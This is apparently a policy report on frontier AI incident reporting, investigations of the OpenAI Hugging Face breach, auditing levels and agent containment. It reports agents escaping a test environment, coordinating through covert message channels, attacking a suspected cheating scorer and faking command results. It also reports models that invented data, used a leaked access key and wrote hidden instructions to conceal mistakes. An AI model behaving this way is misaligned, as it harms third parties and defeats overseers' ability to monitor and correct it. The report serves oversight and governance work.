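Each report describes what happened, any harm, how the company discovered it and what the company will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The first six reports cover these cases:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into 27 of the summaries it uses to continue long tasks.
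- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions in such summaries to hide mistakes from the user or invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures found an exposed access key online and used it without permission, then made up the figures when it still could not find them.
- A model that needed a web page to cite uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user.
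- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to exchange messages.
- Agents told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it.

These disclosures are useful because another developer can search its own models' summaries for hidden instructions, which it might never have thought to do. The reports also show why publishing quickly matters. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of the first case to 9 August and of the third and fourth to 25 May, so the public heard about the first after 38 days and the other two after 114.

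OpenAI warns that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, are not a full list of known cases and do not reflect the full range of severity. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. A familiar failure that keeps happening at the same rate may therefore never appear in a report. Publishing regular figures on how often each known failure occurs would fill that gap.

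Future failures may also be harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. If OpenAI publishes fewer reports next year, that may be because its models misbehave less or because its staff detect less of the misbehaviour.

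The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that expanding existing US transparency laws would be a more durable solution. OpenAI hopes its framework will lead to shared standards and regulation.

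### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, GovAI proposed changes to the reporting laws in the EU and the US states. GovAI recommends that policymakers:

1. make near misses reportable
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an action to an agent
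5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons

The first two recommendations would probably do the most to increase what authorities hear. With both in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents' escape attempts in May and June, and someone outside the company might have connected them before July. These recommendations would also produce the most paperwork. A workable version would require a short form for most near misses and a full report only when the receiver requests one. This depends on the fifth recommendation, because the developer can provide evidence only if it still has it.

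The seventh addresses a failure that reporting alone would not have prevented, since OpenAI had already investigated its alerts and made some repairs before the breach. If a regulator had required a repair plan and checked it, someone would have had to explain why the repairs would stop agents from escaping by another route. Few regulators have the technical staff to do this, and a slow review could delay urgent repairs, so developers should be free to make a repair first and justify it afterwards.

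Sharing the lessons may be easier, because developers already have a private arrangement for it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How they use it is unclear. The agreement is also limited to national security and public safety, so it might not cover lessons about an assistant that invents financial data, and the companies that build products on these models may never receive the warnings.

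## Investigating an incident

After a developer reports an incident, someone has to find out why it happened. Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one. Two employees of METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two teams had very different access, and they disagree on some points that affect what OpenAI should fix.

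### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need a copy of everything that could have shaped the agent's behaviour. That includes its logs and prompts, the exact model weights, and the environment it worked in, with its tools, permissions and network settings. A change to any of these may alter the agent's next step and every step after it.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage, because the fastest way to stop an agent is often to delete the environment it runs in. On 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service, it saved a copy of the service's storage before replacing it with a clean version. On 20 July, responders again had to save files while shutting things down. According to OpenAI, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

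OpenAI copied the message board that day, a week after the breach ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have changed old messages. METR's researchers found failed attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the record much, but they had no transcripts from the last few days and could not rule it out.

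OpenAI preserved and encrypted the weights of its internal research model, the main one in the breach, and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but METR could not question the model or run it again. A sealed environment would have let investigators do both under supervision.

### Access and completeness

The three researchers from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

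OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning verbatim, so they had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they describe.

An outsider who receives records from a company has to check what is missing. METR's researchers did this by picking messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. In the first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to an agent. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, and the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it, so the true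 share of untraceable messages is probably below 5%. Many transcripts still lacked small pieces, and the test cannot detect agents that never used the board. But the test takes little work, and any investigator with two separately kept records can use it.

The next problem was reading the transcripts. If each contained a million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 43 years of full-time work to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked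 for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

METR's researchers could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. A model from another developer might miss different things, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

### Coordination and apparent motive

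OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed on parts of the work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

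The agents' motive is harder to establish. They were taking a cybersecurity test in which they had to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting a particular weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by Redwood's member of the team, reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They were trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI was not using one.

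METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn about the scorer. Its analysis agents classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the researchers did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Keeping solutions out of reach would remove much of the reason to attack if OpenAI is right, but if METR is right, agents that already have the answers may still attack whatever they think is checking their work.

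A model's written reasoning is evidence of its motive but not proof. A model may leave out something that influenced it, or write a justification for a step it would have taken anyway. Investigators can compare the reasoning with what the agent did next. The agent that assigned much of the work wrote that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to drop the attack, which fits its stated reason. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

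The reasoning is more convincing as evidence that the agents recognised the limits of their task. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR later found that agents often acknowledged going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

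The two reports also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI saw no attempt that changed the logs it relied on, while METR found false command results in about 7% of its transcripts, all apparently small tests. Both findings may be correct, because a logging system can accurately record a command result that an agent has faked. Investigators therefore also need records from the machines the agent was acting on.

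### Immediate and underlying causes

The immediate cause of an incident is the last failure that allowed it to happen. Here, it was a set of software flaws that let the agents escape their test environment. The underlying causes are the conditions that made the agents look for a way out and kept people from stopping them. Fixing only the immediate cause leaves the agents free to find another route, as they did after OpenAI's repairs in early July.

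The impossible tasks were probably one underlying cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

Training was probably another cause. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for the result. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. In one such run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply.

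The incident also involved people and procedures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop an experiment.

METR could not examine how training had shaped the agents, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. The public account of the underlying causes therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. On 28 July, METR had proposed broader independent investigations that, as The Decoder reported, would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the causes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

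### Testing an explanation by running it again

Investigators can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, investigators have to compare how often the violation occurs with and without the change. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in 20% of runs when the task is impossible and 5% when it is solvable. In 20 runs of each, investigators would expect four violations and one, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 200 runs of each, they would expect 40 and 10, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

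Investigators can save time by restarting an agent just before the decision they want to understand. For example, they could restore the transcript up to the moment it found the stolen credentials, then generate the next step 200 times with the other agents' messages and 200 times without them. This would show how much the messages affected that one decision. It would not reproduce the breach, which grew out of several days of exchanges among hundreds of agents.

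After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. When OpenAI used the software and instructions from its coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler research set-up. This is encouraging, but the experiments were preliminary and changed the software and the instructions together. They are also better evidence that a remedy works than of what caused the problem.

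The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, because investigators designing a monitor after an incident know what to look for. A harder test would be to have a separate team of agents try to escape the repaired environment in ways the designers have not seen. OpenAI plans to use its own models for this kind of testing. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings and suggest improvements, but METR could not judge the planned fixes under the terms of its agreement.

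### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, so it placed part of the fault in the models. Anthropic put more of the blame for its three July incidents on the test set-up, citing misconfigured environments at its testing partner (Tarre 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). On this account, the models treated the real companies' systems as part of a simulated exercise.

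This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that sells the models. The open connection explains how the models could reach a real company, but not fully why they continued if they saw signs that the company was real.

An outsider could start by asking how often the models had the same opportunity in other runs. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, but in most of the others the model may never have come close to accessing a real organisation's systems. The outsider would need to know in how many runs the model saw evidence that a target was real, and in how many of those it stopped. Six failures in eight such runs would point to a serious problem with the models, whereas six in 6,000 would make the set-up a much better explanation.

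The outsider could then repeat the tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, telling the model in half the runs that the systems might be real. If the break-ins stopped in those runs, that would support Anthropic's explanation. But the model may recognise the copy as artificial and keep breaking in for that reason.

Comparing models would also help. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If one of them stopped far more often than the others under the same conditions, the set-up could not be the whole cause. The false murder tip and the visa applications are also relevant because the model was not doing a hacking exercise in either case. Both cases had gaps in their set-up, but a single misconfigured connection explains the incidents less well when models repeatedly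 acted on real websites under different instructions.

All of these checks require full transcripts, including those of runs where nothing went wrong, so Anthropic's published account of its six bad runs is not enough to answer the question.

### An accident board for AI

METR's researchers needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, see the data and publish non-public details. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators should not have to consider whether reporting a finding will reduce their chances of being invited back.

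The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation and other transport accidents, can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and demand records and testimony without being invited. It cannot fine an airline or change a safety rule, and claimants cannot use its reports on the cause of an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Keeping investigation separate from blame gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. The board publishes its findings and recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and give reasons for any it refuses.

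An AI board with similar powers could order a developer to preserve logs and weights on the first day, then decide for itself what to investigate. For the Hugging Face breach, it could have examined the training runs and the decision to resume testing on 7 July, neither of which METR could examine.

Developers would object that such a board would learn their trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, withheld details of how it had trained its research model. The NTSB handles a similar problem with cockpit recordings. Its investigators listen to them, but by law the board may not release the audio, though it may publish the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could likewise read everything and publish only what the public needs to understand the cause. Information could still leak, but the board would decide what to redact, rather than the company under investigation.

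The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. The NTSB borrows engineers from airlines and manufacturers to help establish the facts, excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers, and has its own staff determine the cause. In AI, engineers with the right knowledge will often work for the developer under investigation or a competitor. An AI investigation board would need permanent staff and strict conflict-of-interest rules, and at first it could probably handle only a few serious incidents a year.

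National security also complicates investigations. A detailed report on how agents broke into a network could help attackers, and copying a model's weights for investigators would give thieves another copy to steal. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, and leave the attack methods out of the public report. It would be harder to protect the board from a government that uses the same models and wants to avoid an embarrassing finding.

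In 2022, the US created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to examine major cybersecurity incidents. In 2024, the board severely criticised Microsoft's security culture after a Chinese group broke into government email accounts. But it could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in the middle of another investigation. A similar board for AI would therefore need its powers and its members' terms set out in law.

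An AI board would also have to work quickly. The NTSB often takes one to two years to finish a report, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. METR and Redwood published their report four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. An AI board could publish the basic facts within a month, as the NTSB usually does, and take longer to determine the causes. If it found an urgent hazard, it could warn other developers before finishing either report.

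## Independent audits between incidents

Unlike incident investigators, auditors can examine a company even when nothing has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes how outsiders could audit the companies that develop the most capable models. The proposal borrows heavily from financial auditing, in which accountants inspect a company's confidential books and publish a conclusion that investors can use.

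### What an audit adds to a model test

A model test shows how a model behaves under conditions the testers chose. An audit also covers the company around the model, including which agents its monitors watch, who reads the alerts and how they respond. OpenAI had a review system that testers would have scored well, but left it unused during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could have found that gap by asking for a list of all running agents and the monitors covering each one.

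Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from one part of it. An auditor may examine the public product while riskier versions of the model run inside the company. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Two systems that are each safe may be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

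To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and decision-making together. For example, hardware records can reveal a large undisclosed training run.

### One audit from start to finish

A developer might run thousands of agents in its own research and claim that a monitor checks all of them and that staff can stop any agent within ten minutes.

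The auditor and the company first agree on the scope, for example all internal agents from July to September, including those in training runs and evaluations. They write down what they left out and why. A company can easily get a good result by keeping the scope narrow, so the auditor needs the freedom to widen it if something looks wrong.

Next they settle the criteria, because outsiders learn little from even a rigorous audit if the criteria are weak. The ten-minute claim is easy to test because it contains a number. If the company had promised only to respond "promptly", the auditor would have to decide in advance how many minutes that means, or the company could later defend almost any delay. Auditors can take criteria from laws, industry practice and the company's own policies, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted set that is detailed enough for frontier AI.

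The auditor then needs access to logs, staff and the working monitor. This creates a security risk, because anyone who sees model weights or security plans could leak them. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's computers at its offices and dividing the most sensitive material among themselves. Software may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a tool that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's test questions, but only on small systems that were not in production. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the company. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence already have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

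The auditor, not the company, should choose which evidence to check. Suppose the developer promised 60 repairs after earlier incidents and never made six of them. If the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of missing all six is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 8%

If the developer had skipped only one repair, the auditor would have a two-in-three chance of missing it. The auditor should therefore check every repair that followed a serious incident and sample the rest, much as financial auditors often check the largest transactions individually.

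The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. The auditor records any objections the company still has, but only the auditor decides the conclusions. The final opinion might be that the company monitored its internal agents from July to September as its policy required, except during two evaluations.

Such an opinion does not cover October or show that the policy was good. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap", because the public often believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Many people would probably also take "audited" to mean "safe". Brundage and colleagues recommend that each report state its scope, its exclusions and how much confidence it supports. They also want an opinion to lapse when the conditions behind it change, for example when the company replaces the monitor.

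Finally, the auditor returns to check the repairs. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for safety, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings that staff can change in an afternoon.

### Testing controls while they run

The 2026 incidents suggest that an auditor should test in practice whether monitoring catches planted cases, whether the incident log is complete, whether staff can shut agents down, and whether the company made the repairs it promised.

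To test monitoring, the auditor can plant cases such as a harmless agent that tries to open a forbidden connection. The staff who handle alerts should not know about the test, but a few senior people must, so that nobody shuts down a real service or calls the police. If the monitor flags all 60 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%, by the rule of three.

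The auditor should also track what happens after each alert. Suppose the monitor flags 57 of the 60 cases, staff open 50 of those alerts, and they pass 20 to someone who can stop the run. The monitor has caught 95% of the cases, but the company could have stopped only a third of them. OpenAI's warnings in June and July failed at these later stages, which a test of the monitor alone would not have covered. The method is still limited because auditors can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

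An incident log can look tidy because staff left things out. To check it, the auditor searches the raw records independently and counts how many of the events found there are also in the log. If the auditor finds 40 events that meet the company's definition of an incident and the log contains 30 of them, the log is about 75% complete. If it has 300 entries in total, the estimated number of incidents is:

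300 × 40 / 30 = 400

About 100 incidents would then be missing from the company's log. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Because the estimate is based on only 40 events, the log could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86% complete. The estimate also tends to overstate how complete the log is, because events that are easy for an auditor to find were probably easy for staff to find too.

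The auditor should choose when to hold a shutdown drill and give no warning, perhaps picking a Sunday night, since the Hugging Face breach happened over a weekend. The auditor measures the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, then checks whether other copies of the agent are still running. A drill on a practice system shows only that staff know the procedure. Testing whether the procedure works requires a drill on a live system, which interrupts real work, so companies will want few live drills.

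To check a repair, the auditor should try to reproduce the original failure, because someone can close a ticket without fixing the problem. Some promises concern people, such as OpenAI's promise to define who can stop an experiment. To check that one, an auditor could read the new rules, then ask the engineer on duty whom they would call.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. The researchers acknowledge that the cost estimates are rough.

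| Level | Usual length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, decision records, past incidents, staff from many teams | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
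| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The main difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 is whether the auditors could detect a company trying to deceive them. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, they can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company is broadly honest. Auditors who make that assumption can miss serious fraud. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist, although auditors had approved its accounts for years.

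Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They were much less certain about AAL-3 and AAL-4. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon, and AAL-4 was perhaps possible by the end of that year.

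The tests of controls in operation need at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor studies one system and relies on the company's own statements for much of the rest. Cost should not be the main obstacle, since a $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Qualified people are harder to find, because an audit may need experts in AI, security, biology and corporate governance.

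### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they and their affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has such a requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

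The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for another auditor to check the audit. The law refers to "materials", which clearly includes documents and logs, but a developer could argue that it doesn't include a surprise shutdown drill.

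The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. If a developer fails to have the audit done, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

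Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole law, but the text limits it to the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related statements about risk. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor can still examine some incident handling, because the developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must follow that framework. But the law's definition of such incidents is essentially the same as the one that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet. A developer could therefore keep a poor record of lesser incidents and still pass the audit.

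The audit also depends on what the developer promises in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Any of the companies could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

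Companies scored especially low on arrangements for checking their own decisions. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. At a company without these roles, an outside auditor may find nobody whose job is to check that staff follow the framework.

Vague wording is an even bigger problem for an auditor. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. An auditor would rarely be able to find that a company had broken a promise only to consider a pause. All 12 frameworks also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

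These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a company could manage risk well and still score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and some of their scoring was subjective. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and companies may have revised their frameworks since 2025.

Compulsory audits could encourage vaguer frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to break. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening some commitments without a clear justification. SB 315 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. But it sets no minimum standard for when a company must stop an agent or how quickly staff must escalate an alert.

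### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to report favorably.

Financial auditing shows how serious auditors' conflicts of interest can be. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. The US then restricted the consulting that auditors may do for companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

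AI auditors will find it harder to stay independent because they have so few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting rules often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. To bring each client's share below 10%, it would need either at least 11 such clients or income from other work.

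Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. Few experts are qualified, and a long wait could exclude many of them, so recent employees might instead do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. SB 315 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, but sets no waiting period and does not limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client.

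It would be better if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could use a similar charge to pay for audits and let the state assign the auditors. This would remove most of the pressure on auditors to please the developer, though the state would need enough expertise to choose well.

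Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the audits, under a public body that can inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation. They oppose leaving the audits mainly to governments, which often struggle to hire and keep specialists. The public body would need members from outside the AI and auditing industries, or it could become too close to the companies it oversees.

### Legal powers and voluntary promises

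By early December 2026, governments and companies had agreed to several kinds of outside scrutiny, but most of it had not started.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Power to compel access | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer | Yes, through a legal duty on the developer | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes, with fines for obstruction | In force; the office has publicly announced only requests for information |
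| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations the state designates and auditors it registers | No clear duty on developers to admit them | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No | Companies have set dates for hiring auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Promised in September 2026 |

The EU currently has the strongest power to evaluate AI models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can request access to a general-purpose model it is evaluating, including its source code, through an API or other means. According to Mondaq, a company that obstructs an evaluation risks the same fine as one that ignores a request for information.

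Article 92 mainly lets the office examine models, so it doesn't replace an audit of the organisation. The office has broader powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including interviewing people and inspecting the company's premises, which would let it check whether anyone reads the alerts. It might find it harder to use those powers on an internal research agent that never became a product.

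California has started by setting rules for auditors. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI models and systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state will decide which organisations qualify under SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that most California laws take effect the following January. A trustworthy list of auditors would also be useful to Illinois, but listed auditors still need developers to give them access.

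In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Its main advantage over SB 315 is speed, since the companies could complete an audit before 2028. They could use these early audits to work out criteria for Illinois if they publish enough detail for others to learn from.

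Unlike annual auditors, embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company every day, so they could notice a monitor that staff have switched off or hear an engineer's doubts before a training run starts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

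AAL-3 requires evaluators to have the authority to examine any area of concern, as well as a presence on site. They would need to be free to choose what to look at, talk to staff without a manager present and publish criticism without the company's approval. They would also need protection from dismissal for an unwelcome finding. Otherwise they would depend on the company's goodwill, as METR's researchers did at OpenAI.

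## Containing an AI agent that acts outside its limits

Auditors and embedded evaluators can find gaps in a company's defences, but when an agent acts outside its limits, the company's own staff have to stop it, sometimes within minutes. A containment playbook sets out in advance who may stop which agents, on what signal and how fast. Computer-security teams have long used similar playbooks. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) gives US civilian agencies one standard procedure for security incidents and another for software vulnerabilities.

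### Deciding when to stop an agent

Speed is the main reason to decide in advance. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds. If an engineer needs ten minutes to read an alert and reach someone with authority, the agent will take another 300 actions in that time. A group of 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, would take 210,000.

Software can stop an agent almost immediately, but it will also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. A company can decide where to use automatic stops by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile when:

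p × H > C, or p > C / H

If pausing one agent wastes $50 of computing and would prevent $20,000 of harm when the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alert in 300 is real. Pausing every agent in the company might cost $2 million. If that would prevent $10 million of harm, the alert has to be more than 20% likely to be real to justify the pause. Automatic pauses therefore make sense for single agents even when the monitor is unreliable, while a company-wide stop will usually need a person's judgement. The harm a pause would prevent is hard to estimate, but a rough figure agreed beforehand is better than one an engineer invents during an emergency.

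On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents probing the internal network and advised that the evaluation could continue. A playbook could have spared them that decision by requiring them to pause any evaluation in which agents probed a forbidden network and to restart it only with a named manager's approval.

When an agent is part of a product, several companies may have a claim to control its off switch. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether that should be the vendor or the customer's head of IT. A sensible default would be to let either stop the agent but require both to agree before it restarts, because an unnecessary stop is usually easier to put right than a late one. This default is riskier when people depend on the agent, so a hospital that uses one to allocate beds needs a manual procedure ready before anyone stops it.

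### Why disconnecting one computer is not enough

Responders to an ordinary intrusion often start by disconnecting the infected computer. This may do little to stop an AI agent, because the agent acts through accounts and online services. Suppose a purchasing agent runs on a company server and can log in to the supplier's website and the company's bank. If staff unplug the server, any payment the agent has already scheduled will still go out, and another agent with the same password can continue the work.

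Participants in NIST's May workshop also raised this problem. NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, in November. According to ExecutiveGov, the report identifies credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" as areas that need more attention. In authorization-scoped containment, responders contain everything the agent has permission to use, wherever it is, instead of one machine.

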